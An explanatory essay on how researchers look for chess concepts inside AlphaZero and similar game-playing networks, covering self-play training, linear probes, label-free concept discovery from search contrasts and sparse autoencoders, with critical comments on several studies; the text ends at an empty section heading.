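# Learning new concepts from superhuman chess systems, and what this suggests for mathematics

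## How AlphaZero plays, and what counts as a concept

AlphaZero is a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate, and became superhuman at all three. Researchers have since looked for chess concepts in the numbers it computes as it analyzes a position. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found traces of many concepts that chess players already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that players lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, holders of the highest title in chess. Chess is the test case, but much of the wider interest lies in mathematics, where AI systems may come to prove results using ideas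 that no person has.

### Learning from self-play

Computers had been beating the best human players since 1997, when Deep Blue defeated the world champion. Those programs relied heavily on human chess knowledge. Stockfish, the computer champion of 2016, scored positions using a weighted sum of handcrafted features, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, and used those scores in a very fast search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which uses no handcrafted features. AlphaZero starts with the rules of the game and a neural network whose parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) are random.

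The network takes a position as input and produces two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy gives a probability for each possible move. The value is a number that estimates how the game will end for the player to move, where −1 is a loss, 0 is a draw and +1 is a win.

At first both outputs are worthless and the program plays more or less at random. But every game ends in a result, and the rules alone settle what that result is, so there is always something to learn from. For each position in a game the program stores the final result, z, and the move probabilities that its look-ahead search arrived at, π. It then adjusts the parameters, θ, to make the following quantity smaller, where p is the policy and v the value:

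l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here (z − v)² is the squared error in predicting the result. The logarithmic term shrinks as the policy gives more probability to the moves that the search preferred. The last term, scaled by a constant c, discourages large parameters. The adjusted network plays the next games, which supply new data, and the cycle repeats. In the 2017 chess run, 5,000 specialised processors generated 44 million games in nine hours. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four hours, and the finished version played a 100-game match against it without losing a game. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that a single design could be both general and strong.

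Why does it matter that no human games went in? McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, the preprint of the later article, give the reason. Image classifiers and language models also turn out to represent human concepts, but they learned from human data and may simply have absorbed the concepts from it. AlphaZero could not have done that. Any human concept in its network is one that it reached on its own, and nothing in its training confined it to the concepts that humans use. (People did still make some choices for it. They laid out the network to match the grid of the board, for instance.)

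### How the search picks a move

The policy can propose a move by itself, but AlphaZero chooses its moves by running a look-ahead procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which uses both of the network's outputs.

The search consists of many short simulations, 800 per move during training. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows one line of play. At every step it favours moves that the policy gives a high probability, moves that have led to good positions in earlier simulations, and moves that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When the line reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program uses that value to update the running average of each move along the line. Moves that do well are simulated more often. At the end the program counts the visits to each available move, and in match play it chooses the one with the most.

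Suppose the policy gives a capture 60% and a quiet queen move 5%. Early simulations will mostly explore the capture. If the positions that follow keep scoring badly, while the few visits to the queen move lead to good positions, the search shifts toward the queen move, which may end up with most of the visits. If it does, AlphaZero plays it. Training also raises the 5%, because the policy learns to match the outcome of the search. McGrath and colleagues call the policy a "prior", a first guess that the search revises. Over millions of games, things that the program could once discover only by looking ahead become part of the network's first guess, which is a good reason to look for knowledge inside the network.

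A good first guess also reduces the number of positions AlphaZero has to search. Silver and colleagues report that it examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. They call this selectiveness arguably more "human-like", though 80 thousand a second is still far more than any person can consider.

### Activations, and concepts as directions

The network has a stack of layers between its input and its two outputs, and each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the one before. The numbers a layer produces for a given position are called its activations, and they are not labeled with what they represent. In the chess network that McGrath and colleagues describe, the main trunk has 20 layers, each with 256 numbers for every square of the board, or 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations per layer. (Layer numbers differ between papers. Schut and colleagues,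 for example, number the trunk's last layer 19.)

The layers put information about the position into a form that a simple calculation can pick up. They add no new information, since all of it is already in the input. McGrath and colleagues draw a comparison with an encrypted image, which contains the same information as the original but is much harder to understand.

The calculation researchers use most is the inner product. A concept vector is a list of weights, one for each activation, and the inner product multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. In a toy layer with three activations and concept weights (2, 0, −1), a position with activations (3, 5, 1) scores 6 + 0 − 1 = 5, and a position with activations (1, 5, 4) scores 2 + 0 − 4 = −2. On this measure, the concept is more strongly present in the first position. The middle activation is the largest in both positions,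 but it has no effect on either score because its weight is 0. Geometrically, the weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the inner product measures how far a position lies along it.

All of this assumes that the network encodes concepts as directions. Schut and colleagues admit that this linearity assumption is strong, but they support it by citing studies in which linear methods extracted complex concepts from networks in several domains. A linear search can miss a concept that the network encodes in another way. For example, if a network represented a concept by making exactly one of two activations large, no choice of weights would separate the positions with the concept from those without it.

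The two research teams define a concept differently. For McGrath and colleagues, a concept is a function that a person writes in advance and that assigns a number to every position. Their simplest example is the bishop pair, where the function gives 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. This definition works well for checking whether a network represents something people already know, but it doesn't help with an unknown concept, because somebody would have to write the function first.

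Schut and colleagues instead define a concept as a "unit of knowledge". They require the knowledge to be useful for some task and the unit to contain no irrelevant detail. For example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can identify beaks in birds. The test is therefore whether one agent can help another solve a task by passing on the concept, which does not need a name. In chess, they look in particular for concepts that motivate a plan, meaning a deliberate sequence of moves. To find these, they use the search as well as the network, whereas McGrath and colleagues studied only the network.

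### What the machine knows and people do not

Schut and colleagues explain their aim with a diagram of two overlapping circles. Circle H represents human concepts and knowledge, and the abilities that these make possible. Circle M represents the same things in a machine. The overlap contains what the two share, and H − M contains what only humans have. Their target is M − H, which contains what only the machine has.

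Their standard example of M − H comes from Go. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, the earlier DeepMind program AlphaGo surprised Lee and the commentators with its 37th move, which players still discuss. Schut and colleagues wanted a structured way to find more such cases, and they chose chess partly because H is unusually well documented there. People have written about the game for centuries, and the Elo rating system gives humans and machines a common scale of strength. The record is still only an estimate of H, since a grandmaster can have an idea that never appears in anyone's games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a possible sign of M − H in a different chess network. Its deeper layers match human concepts less well than its early ones, but a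 poor match to old concepts does not establish that there are new ones.

Schut and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of superhuman strength: sheer computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. Superhuman play alone therefore does not establish that AlphaZero has such knowledge.

People can learn very little from a chess program's computing power. If the program looks at a few million positions and finds no defence to a move, a grandmaster learns only that the move wins in that position. The next position would need its own search, which no person can carry out. Schut and colleagues set this source of strength aside and concentrate on the other two.

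One of AlphaZero's queen moves shows what might be teachable. In a position from Schut and colleagues' article, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1, planning to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, the queenside. The plan looks wrong because it takes pressure off the black king and is slow enough to give Black time to prepare. Yet Schut and colleagues report that it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

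This example also involves calculation, because only a search can show that the natural capture loses the advantage. But a player could remember the plan and look for it in other positions. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the underlying concept as piece manoeuvres that span the whole board, and they warn that any such label oversimplifies.

The example looks more like a new use of known concepts than a concept that people have never formulated. Every grandmaster knows how to regroup pieces and what the queenside is. The surprising part is the judgement that regrouping is right in this position. Schut and colleagues conjecture that human players come to a position with fixed expectations about which concepts are relevant, whereas AlphaZero formed its own associations. They call both new concepts and new uses of known ones "superhuman knowledge" and do not try to separate them. This broad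 usage makes it easier to find something in M − H, but it also means that a success in teaching may not show that anyone has learned a non-human concept in the strict sense, which is a distinction that the system represents and uses and that people have not formulated.

### Recoverability and learnability

Schut and colleagues set out to test the hypothesis that M − H exists and that humans can learn from it. This hypothesis contains two separate claims. The first is recoverability, meaning that a repeatable procedure can locate a concept in a network and isolate it. The second is learnability, meaning that people can apply the concept to new cases after being taught it.

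A procedure might isolate a concept as a direction in the network's activations, yet people might be unable to learn it because it depends on more small features of a position than anyone could keep track of. People can also learn without such a procedure, as players have done by picking up patterns from AlphaZero's games.

Whether a concept can be learned also depends on the learner. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters with reference to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone of things a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with guidance. Machine knowledge far outside a beginner's zone might fall within a champion's. Grandmasters can also learn a pattern from example positions without a verbal explanation, whereas the researchers expect that passing on machine knowledge in other fields may require new language. Mathematics could well be such a field, since a machine's proof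 can be correct without showing the idea that led to it. Schut and colleagues suggest that their method could serve as a framework for other systems, but they tried it only on AlphaZero.

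## Finding human chess concepts inside the network

It makes sense to check that a procedure can find known concepts in a network before using it to look for unknown ones. McGrath and colleagues did this for AlphaZero. For each of a large set of human chess concepts, they trained a simple model, called a linear probe, to predict the concept from the network's activations, then measured how well it predicted the concept on new positions.

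### Where the labels come from

To train a probe, researchers need thousands of positions labelled with the correct value of the concept. That is too many to label by hand, but older chess programs can do it automatically. Stockfish 8 still scored positions with handcrafted features, and several of its scoring functions correspond to things that players talk about, including material, king safety, mobility (how freely the pieces can move), space, threats, and imbalance (an adjustment for the mix of pieces on each side). McGrath and colleagues used the outputs of these functions and Stockfish's total score as labels. They also programmed 116 concepts of their own, such as whether the player to move is in check or has a pawn pinned to the king.

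These labels are convenient but simplified. Stockfish's "king safety" is a formula that programmers wrote for a computer to evaluate quickly, and a grandmaster's idea of king safety is surely richer.

McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 human games at random from the ChessBase archive and removed duplicate positions. For concepts measured on a scale, they trained each probe on 100,000 positions, then used another 30,000 to choose its settings and 30,000 for the final test. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept. Some of these concepts are rare, which limited the smallest training set to 50,363 positions.

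### How a probe works

For each position, the researchers record the activations z at one layer of the network. The probe takes the inner product of these activations with its weights w and adds a constant b:

g(z) = wᵀz + b

Training picks the weights w that make the following quantity as small as possible, where c is the label:

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ|w|

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second term, scaled by a constant λ, penalises large weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero, which is why the regression is called "sparse". For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts its output into a probability. The network's own parameters don't change while the probe is trained. If the probe works, its weights are a concept vector.

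For concepts on a scale, the score is r², the share of the variation in the labels that the probe accounts for:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the labels from their mean)

Suppose the labels of three test positions are 2, 0 and −2, and the probe predicts 1.5, 0.5 and −1.5. The squared errors add up to 0.75, and the labels' squared deviations from their average add up to 8, so r² is 1 − 0.75/8, or about 0.91. A probe that always guessed the average would score 0. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that guessing also scores 0 and 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

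The probe is a simple model because one with enough capacity could learn to detect a concept, such as a pinned pawn, from the raw board. Its success would then reveal nothing about AlphaZero.

Even a linear probe can score well when the network hasn't learned the concept, so its score needs to be compared with a baseline. For instance, a probe could calculate the difference in the number of pawns directly from the input, because it is a sum over the squares of the board. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the raw input, which they treat as layer 0. As a second baseline, they used activations from the network before training, when its weights were random, because random layers can also make a concept easier to read. For the third, they replaced the labels with random ones, and the scores were zero everywhere.

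### What the network encodes, when and where

McGrath and colleagues trained a new probe for every concept, at every layer, and at many points in a training run of one million steps. They show each concept's scores in a "what–when–where plot", with training time on one axis, network depth on the other, and the score as the height.

In many of the plots, scores are low for the raw input and the untrained network, and often stay low at every layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that point in training, they rise steeply over the first layers and level off at around layer 10 of 20. For Stockfish's total score, McGrath and colleagues got their most accurate probe at layer 10 of the fully trained network. The network was never given a human definition of any concept, yet weighted sums of its activations predict many concepts with high, though not perfect, accuracy.

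Some concepts depart from this pattern. Probe scores for whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move rise through the whole network, which suggests that later layers continue to process threats. By contrast, Stockfish's material score becomes harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. Its threats score first becomes easier to predict as AlphaZero improves, then harder. A probe can predict imbalance from the early layers but not from the last one.

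McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because Stockfish automatically searches further when pieces are being exchanged. AlphaZero's search has no such rule, so McGrath and colleagues suggest that its network has to do a little of the looking ahead. If they are right, part of the probe's "error" reflects information that AlphaZero's network represents and Stockfish's formula leaves out.

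### Which concepts predict the value

A probe shows that a layer carries information about king safety. It doesn't show that king safety affects AlphaZero's judgement of a position. To get closer to this, McGrath and colleagues worked in the other direction and tried to predict the network's value output, v, from human concepts alone:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Each c is a concept's value in the position, and tanh maps the total into the range from −1 to 1. A large weight means the concept helps predict AlphaZero's evaluation.

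They first used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights had settled near the piece values that beginners learn from books. They then used six of Stockfish's functions, scaled so that their weights were comparable. The weights for material and space were distinguishable from zero after 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility became distinguishable only after 8,000 steps and did not grow much until 32,000, about when probes begin to find many concepts in the network. The weight for imbalance was small at 32,000 steps, then returned to roughly zero.

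Networks from different training runs can learn basic concepts in a similar order and still settle on different openings. McGrath and colleagues averaged the value results over three runs with different random starting points, and the order above is clear despite the variation between them. They also published a full set of probe plots for a second run. The preferred moves differ more between runs. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest chess openings, Black has two main replies on the third move, and many experts now consider them equally good. In two of four training runs, the policy gave one reply, the Berlin Defence, a probability of about 90%. In the other two, it gave the other reply 86% and 89%.

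Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the study, compared versions of AlphaZero by a different method. He studied games between versions saved at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps, before he had seen the other results. The 32,000-step version won all 100 of its games against the 16,000-step version, and Kramnik put this down to material, which the earlier version understood only crudely. The 64,000-step version then beat the 32,000-step version 79 times, with 20 draws and one loss. Here he saw the main difference in king safety, since the weaker version underestimated attacks and long-term sacrifices. The 128,000-step version judged better still which attacks would work, and could accept a sacrifice, defend, and win with the extra material. (It won 52, drew 20 and lost 8, according to the article, although these add up to 80 games and the match had 100.)

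This is one expert's reading of the games, but it matches the statistics well. In both, material comes first and king safety later. The reading also has the advantage of describing how AlphaZero plays, whereas the probes only show what its activations contain.

### Encoded, used and important

A probe can find imbalance in AlphaZero's early layers, but imbalance contributes almost nothing to predicting the value. The network may compute it as a by-product of something else.

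In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested directly whether an AlphaZero-style program for Hex uses human concepts. In Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex players know many useful patterns. In a "bridge", for example, two pieces have two empty cells between them, so if the opponent fills one, the owner can connect the pieces by filling the other.

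Lovering and colleagues chose nine such concepts and generated 2,500 boards for each, with and without the pattern. They trained linear probes on every layer at 21 points in training. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board using the same fixed shuffle. A shuffled board contains the same information, but its patterns mean nothing in Hex, so the researchers counted only a probe's accuracy above this control.

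The researchers then built 100 test boards per concept where AlphaZero would win if it used the concept and lose if it didn't. The tests had to be this strict because AlphaZero's training rewards winning but not winning quickly. From one nearly won position, it took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 games, so a slow move doesn't prove that it missed a faster one.

By the end of training, the program could use all seven of the concepts that help a player connect pieces. It did worse with the two concepts that identify cells not worth filling. One of these is the "dead cell", an empty cell that cannot affect the result no matter who fills it. The fully trained program still made pointless moves in 25% of the tests of these two concepts, and the probes detected them less clearly. Lovering and colleagues warn anyone hoping to learn from machines that a concept can be provable and useful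 to people, yet matter little to a program that wins without it.

The tests also suggest that the program's search finds a concept before its network learns it, as one would expect when training pushes the policy toward the search's results. The program's play began to improve before the probes' accuracy did, and its search passed the tests before its policy could pass them alone. But Lovering and colleagues don't claim to have proved a causal link, and they did not check whether the program goes wrong on the same boards where a probe fails.

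A network might also use a concept that matters very little to its play. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, by Pálsson and Björnsson, examines this in Stockfish, which has evaluated positions with a neural network since version 12. They trained handicapped versions of the network, each on data with every position containing a certain concept removed, and measured the concept's importance by how much playing strength that version lost. One concept was having a pair of bishops when the opponent does not, which players consider valuable. Another was having exactly five pawns on dark squares, which the researchers invented because it should be irrelevant.

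A concept is important to a network if removing it makes the network play much worse. Pálsson and Björnsson found that the accuracy of linear probes is a "somewhat unreliable" guide to a concept's importance, and they recommend more complex probes together with experiments that remove a concept. In his doctoral thesis, *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta* (2024), Pálsson describes probe results and importance as "only moderately correlated".

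Pálsson and Björnsson's earlier study, *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023), also raises a problem with the labels. It compared Stockfish's network with the handcrafted formula that the network replaced, and found that the network puts more emphasis on dynamic features of a position and evaluates king safety differently. McGrath and colleagues took their labels from the old kind of formula, so a low score for king safety in their plots can mean that AlphaZero lacks the concept or that it has a better one than Stockfish 8 did. This may be why the threats score becomes harder to predict as AlphaZero gets stronger, but nobody has tested this.

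### Do deeper layers become non-human?

The same ambiguity affects the boldest claim in this literature. Lomasov and colleagues studied a chess network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. It is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Its input is a position and a candidate move, encoded as 79 symbols, or tokens. Each of its 18 layers represents each token with 1,024 activations.

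Lomasov and colleagues used 1,500 standard chess positions that experts had labelled by strategic theme, and concentrated on six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares deep in enemy territory where a pawn protects the knight). They trained probes at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. The best probes in the early layers were up to 85% accurate. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, where 50% is chance. They conclude that the deeper layers "drift toward alien representations".

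The probe's accuracy does fall, but that isn't enough to conclude that the network is using non-human concepts. A linear probe can fail for at least three reasons. The network may have dropped the information because choosing a move no longer requires it, kept the concept in a form the probe cannot read, or replaced the concept with something people have never formulated. Only the last would be a non-human concept, and the experiment cannot distinguish it from the other two.

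The second explanation is hard to exclude because of how the probes were designed. Two of the three types read only the move token's activations, so they would miss anything the network stores at the other 78 tokens. The third type reads all the tokens, but it scored only 57–67% on standard chess, 12 to 17 points below ordinary logistic regression on the move token alone. In principle, it could have matched that regression by ignoring the other tokens. It was evidently a poor detector even when the information was there, so its failure in deep layers is weak evidence that the information has gone.

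Results from the other networks also suggest a more ordinary explanation for why human concepts fade in the later layers. In Hex, Lovering and colleagues found that the middle layers best represent long-term concepts, while the final layers best represent short-term ones, which can win the game at once. They suggest that short-term concepts may appear later because they feed directly into the choice of a move. The six concepts in the transformer study are all long-term, so we would expect them to fade toward the output. In AlphaZero, material also becomes harder to read from the later layers, yet it remains a strong predictor of the network's evaluation, so the fading probably doesn't mean that AlphaZero has replaced material with an alien concept.

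Lomasov and colleagues also don't report the baselines McGrath and colleagues used, the raw input and an untrained network. Without them, it isn't clear how much of the 85% in early layers reflects what the network learned. A stronger test would apply more powerful probes, with these controls, to all the tokens in the deep layers. If the probes found the concepts again, the "drift" would be a change in how the network encodes them. If they found nothing, the network would have discarded the concepts, and researchers would still have to show what replaced them.

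Lomasov and colleagues' second experiment used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, so that memorised openings are useless. The transformer plays it far worse than standard chess. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept, and the researchers used them to test probes trained only on standard chess. The table gives the accuracy of two types of probe, a sparse concept vector and logistic regression.

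| Concept | Concept vector, standard chess | Concept vector, Chess960 | Logistic regression, standard chess | Logistic regression, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queenside pawn advances | 83.3% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Kingside pawn advances | 84.6% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 63.3% |
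| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 72.6% |

Accuracy fell for every concept and every type of probe. Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10–20%, but in their results it ranges from about 1.5 to 12 percentage points, and only four of the 18 comparisons reach 10 points. With 40 positions per concept, the smaller drops could easily be due to chance.

Lomasov and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the network memorised patterns and does not understand the concepts. That may be partly right, given how badly the network plays Chess960. But the probe is also a trained model, and it may have relied on patterns specific to standard chess. If knight outposts in the standard positions usually come with a certain pawn structure, a probe can score well by detecting the pawn structure, then fail in Chess960 even if the network represents outposts well. Training the probe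 on Chess960 alone gave even lower accuracy for several concepts, which they take to mean that these positions are harder for the network. Training on only 240 positions would also lower accuracy.

### Beyond the list of labels

Better controls and more removal experiments could settle many of these disputes about use and importance. They would not help with concepts nobody has thought of, because nobody can write labels for them. The levelling-off around layer 10 suggests that this is a practical limit in AlphaZero too. McGrath and colleagues infer that their list of concepts mostly describes the earlier layers, and that the later ones either select moves or compute features the list doesn't include.

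The researchers took what they call a "first step" beyond labels by applying non-negative matrix factorisation to the network's activations. This method finds a limited set of recurring patterns, called factors, and rebuilds each position's activations by adding factors in different amounts, never subtracting them. Because the method uses no chess labels, people have to interpret each factor afterwards by looking at where on the board it is active over many positions.

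McGrath and colleagues recognised human ideas in several of the factors, but most factors in the later layers remain unexplained. An unexplained factor might represent a familiar concept that nobody has recognised in it yet, a mixture of several concepts, or something players don't know, and the factorisation gives no way to tell which.

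## Finding concepts without human labels

Schut and colleagues avoid the need for labels by using AlphaZero's search. For each decision, the search selects one line of play and rejects others that it examined. The method looks for a direction in the network's activations along which the selected line scores higher than the rejected ones. The researchers try to interpret the direction only after finding it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the 2025 article, first described this approach.

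### Static and dynamic concepts

A concept is static if a single position is enough to show it, as with having the bishop pair. A dynamic concept shows up over a sequence of positions. For example, AlphaZero's queen move to c1 looks like just a retreat until the other pieces follow. Schut and colleagues look only for dynamic concepts when they search without labels, and use static ones to check the method.

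From a given starting position, the search produces a preferred line, X⁺ = (x₁⁺, x₂⁺, …, x_T⁺), where each x is the position after one more move by either player. A rejected line, X⁻, is another path through the same search tree, with a worse value estimate or fewer visits. The preferred line might lead to something, such as more active pieces, or avoid something, such as the loss of a piece. The two lines may also be about equally good, which makes the choice between them arbitrary. Schut and colleagues exclude these cases by ignoring pairs with similar values and visit counts.

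### The optimisation problem

Let z⁺ₜ be the activations at some layer for the position at depth t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations at the same depth of the rejected one. The method looks for the vector v that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that vᵀz⁺ₜ ≥ vᵀz⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in v. As with the sparse probes, keeping it small pushes most weights to zero, which Schut and colleagues use to keep irrelevant detail out of a concept. The inequality requires the concept to be at least as strongly present in the preferred line as in the rejected one at every depth. If the concept concerns only the side choosing the plan, Schut and colleagues compare every second position. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is only better than those close to it.

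For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Reversing every inequality turns the solution v into −v, because v and −v have the same sum of absolute values. The calculation therefore doesn't show whether AlphaZero is pursuing one thing or avoiding its opposite, so a person has to judge that from the positions.

The zero vector is always the best solution to the problem as printed, but it represents nothing. If every weight in v is zero, both sides of each inequality are zero, so the inequalities hold, and ‖v‖₁ has its smallest possible value. Neither the main text of the journal article nor the preprint, including its appendix, rules this solution out. In the appendix, Schut and colleagues name the software they used (cvxpy, a Python library) but give no further condition on v. They did obtain nonzero vectors, so their code must have contained a condition that excludes the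 zero vector.

The usual remedy is a margin, which requires the preferred line to score higher by at least a fixed amount:

vᵀ(z⁺ₜ − z⁻ₜ) ≥ 1

The zero vector now fails, because 0 is less than 1. The choice of 1 doesn't affect the direction of v, since a margin of 2 would only double every weight. Fixing the ordinary length of v at 1 would also exclude zero, but would make the problem non-convex. A margin is therefore the more likely fix, though this is a guess about the code.

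### Why one contrast is not enough

A toy layer with three activations shows what the method does with a margin of 1. Suppose that at one depth the preferred position has activations (3, 5, 1) and the rejected one (2, 5, 2). The difference is (1, 0, −1). The middle activation drops out because it is the same in both lines. Suppose the difference at the next depth is (2, 0, −1). If the weights are (a, b, c), the constraints are:

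a − c ≥ 1
2a − c ≥ 1

The vector (1, 0, 0) satisfies both, and the absolute values of its weights add up to 1. The same is true of (0, 0, −1) and of any mixture of the two, such as (0.5, 0, −0.5). No vector with a smaller total satisfies both, because a − c would then be less than 1. Minimizing the total therefore doesn't determine which of these vectors the solver returns.

Suppose the first activation measures how much space White controls and the third measures how many weak pawns White has. In both comparisons, the preferred line has more space and fewer weak pawns. AlphaZero might be playing to gain space, to have fewer weak pawns, or both.

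A third comparison has difference (1, 0, 0.5), because the preferred line has more space but also more weak pawns. This adds the constraint a + 0.5c ≥ 1. The vector (0, 0, −1) gives −0.5 and the even mixture gives 0.25, so both fail. Every other mixture fails too, because any negative weight on the third activation makes the total less than 1. Only (1, 0, 0) is left, so the concept is space.

Extra depths in the same two lines may not supply a comparison like this, because two things that differ between the lines at one depth often still differ at the next. Schut and colleagues therefore also use rejected lines that branch off later. They follow the preferred line for a move or more, then take an inferior continuation from there. If j is the point where a rejected line starts, the constraints become:

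vᵀz⁺ₜ ≥ vᵀz⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every t ≤ T and j ≤ T̃

They generally set T̃ to T − 5, so that even the last rejected line is deep enough to be informative. (With a margin, the comparison has to begin after the two lines separate, because a position they share gives a difference of zero.) The extra lines are meant to reduce noise and make v less likely to mix several unrelated concepts (to be "polysemantic").

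The comparisons with rejected lines reduce the ambiguity but don't remove it. If T were 12, seven rejected lines would give at most 84 comparisons, while the trunk's last layer has 16,384 activations. When there are far fewer comparisons than activations, and no difference vector is a combination of the others, some v will satisfy every constraint whatever the positions are, so finding a solution isn't evidence that AlphaZero has a concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some or many of their vectors represent known concepts or apply to only one position, so they filter the vectors afterwards. They also point out that a plan may involve several concepts, while the method looks for one vector to explain it.

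### Checking the method on known concepts

Before relying on vectors that nobody can name, it is sensible to see whether the same optimisation recovers concepts that people can label. Schut and colleagues did this with several datasets and measured accuracy on examples they had held back. At layer 19, the end of the trunk, the vectors reached these accuracies:

| Concepts | Accuracy on held-out examples |
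|---|---|
| Pieces on the board | 0.99 |
| Stockfish's scoring functions | 0.76 |
| Strategic Test Suite | 0.92 |

The result for pieces is the least impressive, since the network receives the pieces directly as input. The low score for Stockfish's functions fits the results from linear probes, where some of the same functions became harder to read in the later layers. The score of 0.92 for the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of puzzles sorted by strategic theme, is the most encouraging because its concepts are closest to the kind the method is meant to find.

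About ten examples were enough to find a usable vector, whereas the probes in the earlier work on AlphaZero used tens of thousands of labelled positions. A method that needed that many could never work on unknown concepts, because one search from one position supplies only a limited number of contrasts. The preference for sparse vectors probably explains much of the difference, because there are far fewer candidates to choose between if a concept depends on only a few activations.

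These tests cover only part of the procedure, though. With known concepts, a person has already sorted the examples so that they all share the concept. In the search without labels, the preferred positions are certain to have only AlphaZero's preference in common. The accuracies show that the optimisation can find a concept that the examples share, but not whether a preferred line and its rejected alternatives differ by any single concept.

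Schut and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the directions they found. They amplified a concept by adding a multiple of its vector to the activations, then ran the rest of the network on the result. In the toy layer, adding 2 × (1, 0, 0) to the activations (3, 5, 1) gives (5, 5, 1), which raises the concept's score from 3 to 5. If later layers ignored that direction, the move would stay the same. In the experiment, amplification improved the network's puzzle solving.

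Changing the activations along a direction and observing the play gives stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because it shows that the direction affects how the network chooses moves. It is weaker evidence of what the direction represents, since a direction that made the network favour strong moves of every kind would also improve its results.

### Learning many features at once

Solving a separate problem for every vector is slow, and it can't show how the concepts in different plans relate. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) tried to learn a dictionary of concepts together. He used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero, in a version whose network has the same general design as AlphaZero's.

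A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on another network's activations. It turns the activations h into a list of features f, most of which should be zero for any one input, then tries to rebuild h from f. Training makes this quantity small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Here ĥ is the rebuilt version, and the second term penalises using many features at once. Nobody labels the features in advance. Each has its own direction, which contributes to ĥ in proportion to the feature's strength.

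Poupart adds the contrast between good and bad lines. Each input combines the activations for the starting position with those for a later position, taken from either the preferred line or a rejected one. The features come in two groups. Those in group c should capture what the two lines share, and those in group d should capture how they differ. An extra term in the training enforces the split:

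‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The first part is small when the c features have the same strengths in both lines. The second part multiplies each d feature's strength in one line by its strength in the other. A d feature with strength 3 in the preferred line and 0 in the rejected one adds nothing to the loss, while strengths of 3 and 2 add 6. Training therefore discourages any d feature from being active in both lines.

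If this worked well, a simple probe given the d features should be able to tell which kind of line a position came from. Poupart reports the probe's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of the true cases it finds. It scored 0.566 with the d features, 0.537 with the c features and 0.578 with both. With equal numbers of each kind, random guessing would score about 0.5. So the features that were supposed to isolate the difference barely detect it, and they do little better than the features that were supposed to ignore it. (Poupart's text says that the c features did better, but the scores show the reverse.)

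A few features look meaningful. One seems to respond to safe squares for the king, and another to threats by a rook. But Poupart acknowledges choosing these examples by hand. Other features were either almost never active or active too often to mark anything specific.

Poupart's probe may have done poorly because it has to find one rule that recognises good lines in all positions. There may be no such rule, because AlphaZero can prefer one line for its space and another for its safe king. Schut and colleagues' method avoids this difficulty by finding a separate vector for each plan, so the probe's weak result is not clear evidence against it. But the result does suggest that the contrast between preferred and rejected lines is a noisy source of concepts, even for a method that can learn from many plans at once.

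### Look-ahead inside the network

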